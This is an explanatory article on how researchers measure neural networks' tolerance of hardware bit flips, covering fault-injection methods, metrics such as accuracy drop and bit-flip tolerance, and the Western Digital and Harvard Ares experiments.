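# Measuring how well neural networks tolerate hardware faults: accuracy drop, robustness ratio and bit-flip tolerance

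## How faults are simulated and how the damage is scored

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers, called weights. To classify an image, it passes the pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer combines its input with its weights to produce activations, which become the input of the next layer. The chip stores these numbers as bits, and hardware faults sometimes corrupt some of those bits. A network's hardware fault tolerance is the degree to which its answers stay correct when that happens.

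Engineers usually measure a network's fault tolerance by fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting bits in a running or stored model and recording what happens to the output. This measurement is useful partly because a wrong answer in a car or a medical device can hurt somebody. It also helps designers decide how much error protection to add, since protection takes extra memory, time and power, and they need less of it if the network can tolerate more errors.

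### Where bit flips come from

A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0. The textbook cause is radiation, when a neutron from a cosmic-ray shower or an alpha particle from slightly radioactive packaging leaves charge in a memory cell and changes its state. *SPINE* (2026), a fault-injection tool for networks with compact number formats, uses radiation-induced flips as its main fault model. Cutting the supply voltage to save power can also cause flips because it makes circuits less reliable. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, also list wear-out and ageing of the silicon as causes, and Meta (2024) adds manufacturing defects.

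Some faults are deliberate. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) studies electromagnetic pulses aimed at a commercial AI accelerator. It describes earlier work by Breier and colleagues, who used a laser to induce faults in a neural network running on a small microcontroller. The same group later showed that an attacker who can flip sign bits can work out a trained network's parameters from the effects.

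Memory often includes error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit. *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (Qin, Sun and Vucinic, 2017) reports that these codes add 10% to 20% to the storage and slow down loading. Cheap embedded devices may leave them out. Radiation tests have also produced several errors at once, and Ruospo and colleagues point out that the usual codes cannot repair these.

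A transient fault does no lasting damage to the circuit, and the memory works as before once something writes the right value back. A flipped weight can therefore cause wrong answers until the device next loads its weights. A stuck-at fault permanently fixes a bit at 0 or 1, whatever the device writes there. If a weight's bit already holds 0, a stuck-at-0 fault changes nothing, and the same goes for 1, so exactly half of all possible stuck-at faults on stored weights are harmless from the start.

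Stuck-at and transient faults can also do the most harm in different layers. Ruospo and colleagues injected stuck-at faults into a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The share of harmful faults was about 50% higher in the early convolutional layers, which pick out local features of the image, than in the later, fully connected layers. Earlier work on transient faults had found the opposite trend. The test used only 37 images, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a designer who relied only on transient-fault results could easily protect the wrong layers.

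### Why the position of the bit matters

Sixteen-bit floating point, a common format, splits a number into 1 sign bit, 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. If the exponent bits hold the whole number e and the fraction bits hold f, a value from 0 up to just under 1, then the number is

±(1 + f) × 2^(e − 15).

In an example from Qin and colleagues, the bits 0 01101 0101010101 give e = 13 and 1 + f ≈ 1.333, so the number is 1.333 × 2^(−2), or about 0.33. Flipping the first exponent bit changes e from 13 to 29, and the number becomes 1.333 × 2^14, or 21,840.

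Like 0.33, any weight between −1 and 1 has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and almost all trained weights lie in that range. Flipping that bit adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. (The very smallest numbers follow a slightly different rule.) A neuron adds up many weighted inputs, so one weight in the tens of thousands dominates the sum. Flips in the other bits matter far less. Flipping the sign bit turns 0.33 into −0.33, and flipping the last fraction bit changes it by about 0.0002.

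A fixed-range integer code limits how far a flip can move a weight. The designer takes the smallest and largest weights in the network, divides the interval between them into equal steps (65,536 for a 16-bit code), and stores each weight as a step number. Every bit pattern therefore stands for a value within the interval. Flipping the top bit moves the weight by half the range, flipping the next bit moves it by a quarter, and each lower bit moves it half as far as the bit above. With a range from −1 to 1, flipping the top bit would turn the 0.33 that became 21,840 into −0.67.

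Experimental results match the arithmetic. When Ruospo and colleagues corrupted 32-bit floating-point weights, every harmful fault was in an exponent bit, while faults in the sign or fraction bits had little or no effect. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a paper on dividing a network among several small chips, cites earlier studies that found that the damage depends on the location of the fault, the significance of the bit and the number format. A difference in fault tolerance between two networks that use different formats is therefore partly due to the formats.

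### The injection loop

Most experiments follow the same loop, which Ruospo and colleagues set out as a short algorithm:

1. Run the fault-free network on a test set. Record its accuracy, A0, and each separate prediction.
2. Choose the fault sites, for example one bit of one weight.
3. Flip those bits, or force them to 0 or 1 to imitate a stuck-at fault.
4. Run the test set again and record the accuracy under faults, Af.
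5. Restore the original values.
6. Go back to step 2 with new fault sites, and average the results at the end.

The restoring step keeps the trials separate. Without it, faults accumulate, and the tenth result reflects ten sets of faults. *SPINE* deliberately accumulates faults until the network's mispredictions reach a set limit.

Researchers have to choose fault sites at random because testing every possible fault would take too long. The digit-reading network in the experiment by Ruospo and colleagues is tiny by current standards, but one of its layers has about 3.2 million weights of 32 bits each. With two stuck-at faults per bit, that layer has 205,520,896 possible faults. Each image took about 47 milliseconds, so trying every fault in the layer on all 37 images, one after another, would take more than eleven years.

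Nearly all of these experiments inject faults in software, by changing numbers inside the model without simulating the chip. This is much faster than simulating or irradiating hardware, but it reflects the hardware's behavior less accurately.

### One fault per run, or a flip rate

The experimenter must also choose how many faults to inject at step 3, and there are two main designs. One injects a single fault in each run. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for estimating reliability from a sample of faults, uses this design and describes it as common in the field. This design suits faults rare enough to occur one at a time, and it lets the engineer know which bit was responsible when an answer goes wrong.

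The other design flips each bit independently with probability p, called the flip rate. Qin and colleagues do this with stored weights, averaging the accuracy of 40 corrupted copies of a network at each flip rate. A network with N weights of 16 bits each receives 16Np flips on average, so at a flip rate of 1 in 100,000, a million weights receive about 160 flips and ten million receive about 1,600. This design suits worn or undervolted memory, where errors occur all over the chip.

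Single-fault experiments can sometimes predict the effect of many faults. Meta injected a fixed number of random flips, from 1 to 128, during each run of a recommendation model. In the layers nearest the output, a single flip made the answer wrong 0.4% of the time, and 128 flips made it wrong 40% of the time. If each flip independently had a 0.4% chance of making the answer wrong, 128 flips would do so with probability 1 − 0.996^128, which is also 40%. The flips therefore seem to have acted almost independently, and a single-fault experiment would have been enough to predict the result for 128.

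How resilient a network appears relative to others can depend on whether the test injects a fixed number of faults or applies an error rate. Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) compared 11 models using *TensorFI*, a tool that supports both designs, although its error rate applies to operations, such as multiplications, rather than to single bits. With one fault per run, a recurrent network, a type that carries an internal state from step to step, was the most resilient, with wrong outputs in under 1% of trials. With one fault in each type of operation, that figure rose to around 38%. Under an error rate, the network was among the four models that did markedly worse than the others. Chen and colleagues explain that a single fault leaves most of the internal state intact, while an error rate produces more faults in this network because it performs so many operations.

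Both designs face objections. Ruospo and colleagues note that multiple faults are becoming more common as transistors shrink, which weakens the single-fault assumption. Some researchers respond by flipping bits at a rate that they raise step by step. Others corrupt a chosen percentage of the bits in a chosen percentage of the weights. Ruospo and colleagues object that the possible patterns are practically endless and that an arbitrary selection can make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Independent flips at a stated rate avoid that problem because they have a definite probability distribution, and an average over random copies is a fair estimate for that distribution. Real chips may not produce independent flips, however, since one energetic particle can upset several neighbouring cells.

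### Faults in weights and faults in activations

The damage depends on where faults occur as well as how many there are. The network uses the same weights for every input, so a corrupted weight can affect the whole test set, but it does harm only when a calculation uses it. Meta found that the large lookup tables in its recommendation model were not very vulnerable to a single flip, because each request reads only a few of their entries. Activations are recomputed for each input, so a transient fault in one affects only a single answer.

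Qin and colleagues corrupt only weights, while Chen and colleagues corrupt only the outputs of operations and assume that the weights are correct. *MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that can do either. It picks the same positions every time to imitate permanent faults and random positions to imitate transient ones. There is no reason to expect a flip rate of 1 in 100,000 in the weights to give the same accuracy as the same rate in the activations.

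### Three measures of the damage

Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes, and an experimenter measures its accuracy at four flip rates. The figures are invented.

| Flip rate p | Average accuracy A(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% |

The accuracy drop is the number of percentage points lost:

accuracy drop = A0 − Af.

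At a flip rate of 1 in 10,000 it is 80 − 60 = 20 points.

The robustness ratio is the share of fault-free accuracy that the network keeps:

robustness ratio = Af / A0.

At the same flip rate, the robustness ratio is 60 / 80 = 0.75. The ratio equals 1 − (accuracy drop / A0), so for any one network the two measures give the same information. They can rank networks differently only when the networks start from different accuracies. Neither measure corrects for guessing. A network damaged enough to pick classes at random would still be about 10% accurate here, for a ratio of 0.125.

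Bit-flip tolerance turns the question around. The experimenter fixes the accuracy that the network must keep and looks for the flip rate:

bit-flip tolerance = the largest p for which A(p) ≥ x × A0,

where x is the share of fault-free accuracy to keep. Qin and colleagues call this quantity R(x) and set x to 0.95, a choice that affects the answer. In the example the network must then stay at or above 0.95 × 80 = 76%. It manages 77% at 1 in 100,000 and only 60% at 1 in 10,000, so its tolerance is 1 in 100,000. More exactly, the tolerance lies somewhere between those two rates, and only tests at more closely spaced rates could narrow it down.

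The measures need different experiments. An accuracy drop or robustness ratio can be computed from a single flip rate or number of faults, but it means little unless that setting is reported. Bit-flip tolerance requires tests at a series of flip rates, so a study with one fault per run cannot be used to measure it.

Many papers report none of these three measures and instead count silent data corruptions, which are wrong results that come without a crash or warning. The rate of these corruptions depends on how a paper defines "wrong". Chen and colleagues count any misclassification, and for a model that steers a car they try four limits, from 15 to 120 degrees of error in the steering angle. Ruospo and colleagues compare each answer with the fault-free network's answer, and count a fault as unsafe if the top prediction changes or its confidence moves by more than 5%. By that standard, a fault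 is unsafe even if it replaces one wrong label with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged, or corrects a mistake, which raises accuracy. The share of changed predictions therefore sets only an upper limit on the accuracy drop.

### The missing standard

In 2023 Huang and colleagues complained that the field had no standard metrics for injecting errors or for evaluating networks under them, so different tools could give different results. They added that many tools did not make clear how they had converted a model's weights to a compact number format, which biases the outcome.

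No agreed set of measures appears to have emerged since. In 2024, Meta proposed its parameter vulnerability factor as a standard metric. It is the probability that a corrupted parameter leads to an incorrect output. Each user decides what counts as incorrect, which makes the metric easy to adopt but limits what it can standardise. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks in general, but its abstract does not mention hardware faults.

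The most practical step so far is *Benchmark Suite for Resilience Assessment of Deep Learning Models* (Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues, 2026), which provides a shared set of 16 image models, their data and the exact lists of faults to inject. For image classifiers, the suite scores each result as masked (the output scores do not change), non-critical (the scores change but the prediction stays the same) or a wrong prediction. It does not use accuracy drop, robustness ratio or bit-flip tolerance as a common scale.

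A small experiment led Bolchini and colleagues to share their trained models, not just the designs. They injected the same faults at the same sites in five versions of one network design, ResNet20, all trained on the same images and all about 91% accurate. The rates of wrong predictions differed, and the gap between two of the versions was 0.28 percentage points, or 465,556 of about 166 million predictions. Papers that test ResNet20 with their own weights are therefore testing networks that can differ in fault tolerance, even when the fault-free accuracies match.

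## The highest tolerable flip rate: storage errors at Western Digital, 2017

In 2017, Qin and colleagues at Western Digital, which made hard disks and flash memory, wanted to know whether a stored neural network needs error correction at all. They had two reasons. When a model is too large for a processor's fast memory, the processor has to keep fetching weights from storage, and the extra bits of an error-correcting code slow every fetch. Other engineers were designing chips that do a network's arithmetic inside the storage itself, and those designs may have to weaken error correction or give it up.

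The team simulated storage without error correction and looked for the flip rate at which each network became too inaccurate. Their R(x) is the bit-flip tolerance defined in the previous section, where x is the share of accuracy to keep, 0.95 by default. This definition is early and unusually explicit. They also published many of the accuracies used to calculate R(x), so readers can work out how it changes with x.

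### Three image tasks

The team trained each network with ordinary floating-point numbers and then converted the weights to the 16-bit fixed-range code. The conversion lowered the accuracy of their digit-reading network by only 0.02 percentage points. Each accuracy under faults is an average over 40 corrupted copies.

The network that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection, had a tolerance of about 0.012, or one bit in 83. At that rate, roughly one weight in six contains at least one wrong bit. The tolerance was 2 bits in 100,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and 1 bit in 1,000,000 for a network that told cats from dogs in larger photographs.

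These figures span a factor of 12,000, so no single flip rate would have suited all three networks. At 1 in 1,000, the digit network loses less than a tenth of a point, but that rate is fifty times the highest the CIFAR-10 network can tolerate. Bit-flip tolerance avoids this problem because it is measured at the rates where each network starts to fail.

Qin and colleagues concluded that more sophisticated models and datasets are more vulnerable. Size alone does not explain the gap. The CIFAR-10 network tolerates a flip rate 600 times lower, but it has only about eight times as many weights, so it receives only about eight times as many flips at a given rate. The rest of the gap is hard to attribute because the network, the images and the task all changed together.

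They also tested a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It contains an LSTM layer, a common kind of recurrent layer, and an embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers. They corrupted one of these layers at a time and reported a tolerance of about 0.012 for each. The digit network had the same tolerance with errors in all its layers at once, so the review network would presumably have a lower tolerance if all its layers were corrupted together.

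### How the threshold changes the answer

For the digit network, the published accuracies run from a flip rate of 0 to 0.014 in steps of 0.001. That is enough to recompute the tolerance for stricter thresholds:

| Share of accuracy to keep, x | Accuracy required | R(x) | Digits misread per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99.51% | 0.001 | 48 |
| 0.99 | 98.61% | 0.006 | 115 |
| 0.98 | 97.62% | 0.008 | 184 |
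| 0.95 | 94.63% | 0.012 | 513 |

If the network must keep 99% of its accuracy instead of 95%, its tolerance halves. At 99.9%, it falls to a twelfth of the 95% figure. Two papers could therefore correctly report tolerances of 0.012 and 0.001 for the same network and faults.

The last column shows why the choice of x matters. Without faults, the network misreads 41 digits in 10,000. At its official tolerance of 0.012, it misreads about 513, more than twelve times as many. For a very accurate network, a 5% loss of accuracy can mean a large increase in mistakes, and a bank that used this network to read cheques would be unlikely to accept so many.

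The digit network's accuracy declines gradually as the flip rate rises, so its highest tolerable flip rate depends heavily on the threshold. A network whose accuracy held steady and then dropped sharply would have nearly the same tolerable flip rate at a 99% threshold as at 95%.

The LSTM's fault-free accuracy is 87.77%, so the 95% threshold is 83.38%. Its average accuracy is 83.69% at a flip rate of 0.013 and 82.78% at 0.014. R(0.95) is therefore 0.013 by the definition, but Qin and colleagues give about 0.012.

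The discrepancy is small, but the same results show a gap in the definition. Average accuracy does not fall steadily as the flip rate rises. Between 0.009 and 0.013 it rises and falls within a range of 0.08 points, most likely because 40 random copies are too few to average out chance variation. If a user required 83.67% accuracy, the network would pass at 0.009 and 0.010, fail at 0.011 and 0.012, and pass again at 0.013. The highest passing rate would be 0.013, but the last rate before the first failure would be 0.010.

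Some networks get worse when there are fewer faults. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on one fixed pattern of faulty memory cells. With 2.5% of the bits faulty, the network misclassified 7.87% of images. With only 1% faulty, all from the same pattern, it misclassified 14.14%. Apparently, training had fitted the weights to the full set of faults, so removing some of the faults increased the error. If the user's limit were 10% misclassified, a literal reading of R(x) would give 2.5% or higher, even though the network fails at 1%. It is safer to require a network to pass at the stated rate and at every lower rate tested.

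### Zeroing damaged weights

Qin and colleagues also proposed a low-overhead repair, which they call weight nulling. Fifteen of the 16 bits hold the weight, and the last is a parity bit, chosen so that the 16 bits contain an even number of 1s. If an odd number of bits flip, the number of 1s becomes odd and the check fails. The check does not reveal which bits flipped, so the original weight is lost, and the repair replaces it with zero. Most trained weights are close to zero, so this is a decent guess. Setting the weight to zero deletes one connection between two neurons.

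| Task | R(0.95) without repair | R(0.95) with repair | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.012 | 0.021 | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 50 times |
| Cats against dogs | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 250 times |

The repair seems to work best where it is most needed, and Qin and colleagues conjecture that large networks on complicated image tasks could gain by orders of magnitude. A rough calculation suggests that the parity check itself produces much of this pattern.

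Parity catches single flips and misses double ones. Sixteen bits contain 120 possible pairs, so at a low flip rate p about 120p² of the weights suffer an undetected double flip. That leaves 240p² surviving flips per weight, compared with 16p without the repair. Now assume that zeroed weights do no harm, and that the network fails at the same density of surviving flips as before. If R₀ is the tolerance without repair, the new tolerance is the p for which

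240p² = 16R₀, or p = √(R₀ / 15).

This gives 0.0012 for CIFAR-10 and 0.00026 for cats versus dogs, close to the measured 0.001 and 0.00025. For the digit network it gives 0.028, higher than the measured 0.021. At the measured rate, the repair already sets about a quarter of the weights to zero, and the assumption that this does no harm probably no longer holds.

Dividing the new tolerance by R₀ gives an improvement of 1 / √(15R₀), which is largest for the network with the lowest R₀. A 250-fold improvement therefore partly reflects how fragile the network was before the repair. Even after the repair, the cats-and-dogs network tolerates only about a fiftieth of the flip rate that the digit network tolerates without it.

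The value of the improvement depends on how often the user's memory produces errors. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) collects error rates from working data centres. ByteDance's servers averaged 0.07 errors per memory device per month with DDR4, a standard kind of server memory. Huawei found 35 per device per month with HBM2, the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors. A device holds billions of bits, so if each error is a single flip, even 35 a month come to fewer than one bit in ten million. The cats-and-dogs network can tolerate ten times that rate without any repair, so its owner would not notice a benefit from a 250-fold improvement.

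The repair helps when a memory's flip rate lies between the old limit and the new one, as with worn flash without error correction or a chip running on too little voltage. A similar improvement could matter for more fragile models. Ko and colleagues injected flips into the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Its accuracy fell at a flip rate of 1 in 10 billion, and at 1 in a billion every trial was at the level of guessing. This is partly due to the 16-bit floating-point number format, in which one flip can produce an enormous value. Thirty-five uncorrected errors a month in each device would be a serious problem for such a model.

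### From flip rate to voltage

Bit-flip tolerance is useful mainly because memory engineers already work with flip rates. They measure how often a flash chip returns a wrong bit and how quickly errors increase as they lower the supply voltage. If they know a network's tolerance, they can find the lowest voltage that keeps the flip rate within it. An accuracy drop measured at one flip rate shows only whether that rate is acceptable.

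Koppula, Orosa and colleagues (2019), in *EDEN*, turned this into a procedure for DRAM, the main memory of most computers. They retrained each network with errors present to make it more tolerant of them, then searched for the highest flip rate that lowered accuracy by less than 1%. They then looked up how far they could lower a particular memory module's voltage before its flip rate passed that limit. With 32-bit weights, SqueezeNet, a small image network, tolerated a flip rate of 0.5%, which let them lower the voltage by 0.10 volts from the normal 1.35. VGG-16, a much larger network, tolerated 5%, which let them lower it by 0.35 volts.

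The threshold affects how much energy is saved. In simulations of ordinary processors, Koppula and colleagues saved an average of 21% of memory energy when they allowed a loss of up to 1% of accuracy, and 16% when they allowed none, so most of the saving required no loss of accuracy.

They also used a repair much like weight nulling, but without a parity bit. In floating point, most harmful flips produce very large numbers. Most of SqueezeNet's weights lie between −5 and 5, for example, so a weight in the millions is almost certainly wrong, and the memory controller can replace it with zero. Across eight networks with 32-bit weights, this raised the tolerable flip rate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. Zeroing the bad value gave higher accuracy than replacing it with the nearest plausible one.

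Stutz and colleagues made the same link for SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip. If a network tolerates a flip rate of 1%, the designer can cut this memory's energy use by roughly 30%. The flip rate rises exponentially as the voltage falls, so each tenfold gain in tolerance allows about the same further cut in voltage. A 250-fold gain would therefore allow only about 1.4 times the voltage cut of a 50-fold gain.

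A flip rate doesn't fully describe a memory's errors, because memories with the same rate can have different error patterns. In DRAM, weak cells sometimes line up along a column. Koppula and colleagues found that accuracy fell earliest with this pattern, particularly for 32-bit floating-point weights, because in their setup one column held the top bits of many numbers. The Western Digital tolerances assume independent flips, so an engineer could not safely apply them to a memory with weak columns.

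### Where later work sets the threshold

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. Its digit network has about 330,000 weights and its CIFAR-10 network fewer than three million, while many current language models have billions. Researchers still use its measure, but much of the later work sets a stricter threshold than 95%. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier papers on unreliable memory that kept the accuracy loss below 1%. Stutz and colleagues report energy savings for accuracy losses of up to 1 and 2.5 percentage points.

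Mubarik and colleagues at the chip maker AMD set a separate limit for each kind of task, because accuracy does not suit every model. An image classifier's accuracy may fall by one percentage point, and a speech recogniser's word error rate may rise by one point. A language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, may rise by 1%. The team uses these limits to decide how many low-order bits of each number can go without error correction.

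Papers on language models agree less about how much loss is tolerable. *SHIELD* (2026), a memory design for running them on small devices, allows perplexity to worsen by 3%. *KVNAND* (2025), a design that runs them from flash, allows either accuracy or perplexity to worsen by 10%. The tolerances from these papers can't be compared until they are recomputed with a common threshold, which requires the full accuracy curves.

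The highest tolerable flip rate can depend even more on which bits are exposed to errors than on the threshold. In *SHIELD*, perplexity worsens quickly once the flip rate in the model's short-lived working data passes 1 in a million. The same data tolerates a flip rate of up to 25% in its other bits if the sign and exponent bits are protected.

Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, plot accuracy against flip rate and measure the area under the curve, so they don't have to choose a threshold. They scale the area so that a network with perfect accuracy at every rate would score 1. The score reflects the whole curve, including gradual losses that a single cut-off misses. But the experimenter has to choose the range of flip rates, which also affects the score, and an engineer cannot use the area to choose a voltage. Both the area and R(x) are calculated from average accuracy, so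 neither shows how badly the worst copies did.

Parity methods have also improved greatly since weight nulling. *SANAI* (2026) embeds its check bits in 8-bit weights, so they need no extra memory. It keeps three image networks within about one point of their fault-free accuracy on CIFAR-10 at flip rates up to 12%. Weight nulling tolerated a flip rate of 0.1%, also on CIFAR-10, though with a different network and number format and a looser threshold.

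Designers of in-storage computing still use error correction. *KVNAND* does much of a language model's arithmetic inside flash chips, the kind of design Qin and colleagues had in mind, but first passes the data through a light error-correcting code. *NVLLM* (2026), another flash design, checks each block of weights as it arrives, uses clean blocks immediately and holds damaged ones until they are corrected.

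## Six networks on one scale: the Ares experiments at Harvard, 2018

Qin and colleagues let a network lose 5% of its accuracy before they counted it as failing. A year later, in *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) looked for the highest flip rate at which a network made no more mistakes than it did without faults, which is R(1) in the Western Digital notation. The Harvard team wanted to know how far chip designers could lower the voltage or cut back on error correction. Ordinary computing typically requires error rates of around 1 in 10¹⁵, so even a modest tolerance for faults could save a lot.

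Ares, the team's fault-injection tool, is software that runs on a graphics processor. Flipping bits in the weights before a run adds no running time, and flipping bits in the activations during a run slows it by a factor of 3.5 at most. Older tools that intercept a program's instructions could slow a run by a factor of up to 488, which is too slow for a study that needs many random fault patterns at each of many flip rates.

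The team tested six networks. Two recognise handwritten digits, one recognises spoken digits, one sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10, and two sort larger photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes.

| Network | Task | Weights | Error without faults | Average flips at a rate of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNetFC | Handwritten digits | 0.27 million | 1.68% | 0.4 |
| LeNetCNN | Handwritten digits | 0.6 million | 0.9% | 1 |
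| CF-VGG | CIFAR-10 | 7.9 million | 10.17% | 13 |
| TiGRU | Spoken digits | 10 million | 3.6% | 16 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 25 million | 31% | 40 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 135 million | 35% | 216 |

The last column is our own calculation and assumes 16 bits per weight. It shows that the same flip rate can produce very different numbers of faults in different networks. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, most copies of LeNetFC contain no faults, while a copy of VGG16 contains about 200.

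### The knee in the curve

As the flip rate rises, error follows the same pattern in all six networks. It stays almost flat until a bend in the curve, called the knee, after which it climbs exponentially and the network fails.

Reagen and colleagues found that the zero-loss rate was consistently orders of magnitude below the knee, usually with a gradual decline in accuracy between the two. A designer who can accept slightly more mistakes may therefore be able to use memory with a fault rate well above the zero-loss rate.

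To see how long the gradual part of the decline lasts, the team corrupted one layer or block of layers at a time and recorded the fault rates at which the error had risen by 1%, 5% and 10%. These rates were furthest apart in VGG16 and closest together in ResNet50. VGG16's layers therefore declined most gradually, although the network had the lowest zero-loss rate of the six and looks the most fragile by that measure.

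These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of the fault-free error. A 10% rise takes LeNetCNN's error from 0.9% to 0.99%, or nine more misread digits in 10,000, and the network keeps 99.9% of its accuracy. The same rise takes VGG16's error from 35% to 38.5%, and the network keeps 94.6% of its accuracy, slightly below the minimum Qin and colleagues allowed. Both networks make 10% more mistakes, but VGG16's robustness ratio falls about sixty times as far.

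### Nine flips or fifty-eight

To compare the networks on equal terms, the team stored all the weights in the same 16-bit format. VGG16 then had a zero-loss rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 bit in 250 million, and LeNetCNN had a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 bit in 170,000. By this measure, LeNetCNN is 1,500 times as tolerant as VGG16.

But VGG16 has 225 times as many weights. Reagen and colleagues don't convert their rates into numbers of flips, but the sizes in their paper are enough to do it:

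VGG16: 135 million weights × 16 bits × 4 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 9 flips

LeNetCNN: 0.6 million weights × 16 bits × 6 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 58 flips

Measured by number of flips instead of by rate, LeNetCNN's lead over VGG16 shrinks from 1,500 times to less than 7. Most of the difference in rate came from the number of bits that could go wrong, and much less came from how well each network tolerates a wrong bit. The two measures could even have ranked the networks differently. If VGG16 had tolerated a bit-flip rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸, it would have survived 86 flips to LeNetCNN's 58, but LeNetCNN would still have been 150 times ahead by rate.

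Flip rate is the right unit when both networks would use the same kind of memory. If 1 in 100 million bits in that memory is wrong, VGG16 has about 22 wrong bits, which is over its limit, while nine in ten copies of LeNetCNN have none. The larger network is at greater risk, and its designer has to account for the extra faults even though they come from its size. The flip rates therefore support Reagen and colleagues' conclusion that designers should choose the voltage and error correction separately for each model.

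Flip count is the better unit when something other than the size of the memory limits the number of faults. A single particle strike is one example. Given that a strike has happened, the engineer wants to know how likely one flip is to do harm, and the other two billion bits in VGG16 don't add any flips. (They do matter for the risk over a year, since a larger memory gets hit more often.)

An attacker may also be limited to a small number of bit flips. However, attackers choose which bits to flip, so 9 and 58 random flips are far too high as estimates of what the networks would survive in an attack. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), a paper on defending language models, traces some catastrophic failures to a single flipped bit. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) treats random errors and attacks separately, using a flip rate for low-voltage memory and a search for harmful bits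 to represent the attacker.

A study can easily report both the number of flipped bits and the flip rate. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, plot accuracy against each. When they corrupt one part of a network at a time, they use only the rate, because the parts contain different numbers of bits. After they retrained MobileNetV2, an image network, with faults present, it withstood three times as many flips for a 1% loss of accuracy. The rate it withstood also tripled, because the network stayed the same size.

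Some papers define the rate differently. Mubarik and colleagues, for example, use the probability of a flip in each stored number. Dividing that probability by the number of bits per stored number gives a rate per bit.

### What an unused integer bit costs

A drawback of the shared format is that it has more bits than five of the six networks need. Its 3 integer bits and 13 fraction bits cover values from about −4 to 4, a range that only ResNet50 needs. The other five lose no accuracy with 2 integer bits, which cover −2 to 2, and they also need fewer fraction bits.

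A number format with a wider range makes the worst bit flips larger. Flipping the top bit of a weight near zero changes it by about 4 in the shared format and by about 2 in the tighter one. All five networks tolerated higher flip rates in their own formats. LeNetFC, which needs only 8 bits per weight, tolerated a rate ten times higher, but this is only five times as many flipped bits because its own format also halves the number of bits.

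Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, worked out how the range and the number of bits contribute. Suppose a format covers −B to B with b bits, so that a flip in the top bit changes the value by B and each lower bit counts half as much. The typical change (the root mean square, which gives large changes more weight) is

B × √((1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) / b) ≈ B × √(4 / 3b).

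For 8 bits that is 0.41B, and for 16 bits 0.29B. A flip in a 16-bit number therefore does less damage on average, but at the same flip rate there are twice as many flips. Independent errors add as the square root of their number, so the two effects cancel, and the total disturbance depends only on B × √p, where p is the flip rate. In simulations on two image networks, the disturbance was likewise about the same with 8 and 16 bits, and it rose almost in proportion to the range.

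Halving the range should therefore let a network tolerate four times the flip rate. LeNetFC's tolerance rose tenfold, so the formula seems to leave something out, although the highest flip rate that causes no accuracy loss is also hard to measure precisely.

Accuracy in the Ares experiments dropped sharply at a flip rate of about 1 in 10 million, while another group's networks stayed accurate until about 1 in 100,000. Huang and colleagues argue that both results are correct and that most of the difference comes from the number format each group used.

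The code for negative numbers also affects fault tolerance. In two's complement, the usual code for signed integers, flipping the sign bit of a small weight moves it by half the range, while in sign-magnitude code the same flip only turns x into −x. Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance*, retested the six Ares designs and found that sign-magnitude code raised the tolerable flip rate by up to ten times without extra storage, nearly as much as perfect protection of the sign bit. A change of code can therefore matter more than the sevenfold gap in flips between LeNetCNN and VGG16.

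### Layers and activations

Within a single network, the zero-loss rate differed between layers by as much as 2,781 times, the gap between CF-VGG's fourth block of layers and its first fully connected layer. Layer size probably explains some of this gap too, since the network's convolutional layers together have about 28 times as many weights as its fully connected layers. If the fully connected layer is the more tolerant one, as seems likely, the two could still differ around a hundredfold in the number of bit flips they tolerate. A designer could use a gap that large by putting the fragile layers in more reliable memory.

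Because the last layer of LeNetFC has only a thousand weights, its error visibly rises in steps, each at a flip rate high enough to add one more flip on average. If Ares flipped every bit independently, the average error would rise smoothly. The steps suggest that Ares instead calculates the expected number of flips, rounds it to a whole number and places that many at random.

The team also corrupted activations while leaving the weights intact. In the two ImageNet networks, activations tolerated flip rates up to 50 times higher than weights did. Reagen and colleagues attribute this to reuse, because a convolutional layer applies each weight across the whole image, while a wrong activation affects only a small area. The number of values also contributes, as VGG16 has nine times as many weights as activations.

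### The check against a fabricated chip

The team then compared Ares with real hardware, which few fault-injection studies had done. They used a low-power processor chip for small fully connected networks, described in *DNN Engine* (Whatmough, Lee and colleagues, 2018). The chip ran a digit-reading network with three layers of 256 neurons. The team lowered the voltage of the memory that held the weights. At each voltage, they measured the classification error on the full test set while counters on the chip recorded memory errors. They then had Ares inject random bit flips at the same average rate.

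The simulated and measured errors differed by 12% on average. This must be a relative difference, because the classification errors reached only about 15%. For example, when the chip misread 5% of digits, a typical simulation would have given 4.4% or 5.6%.

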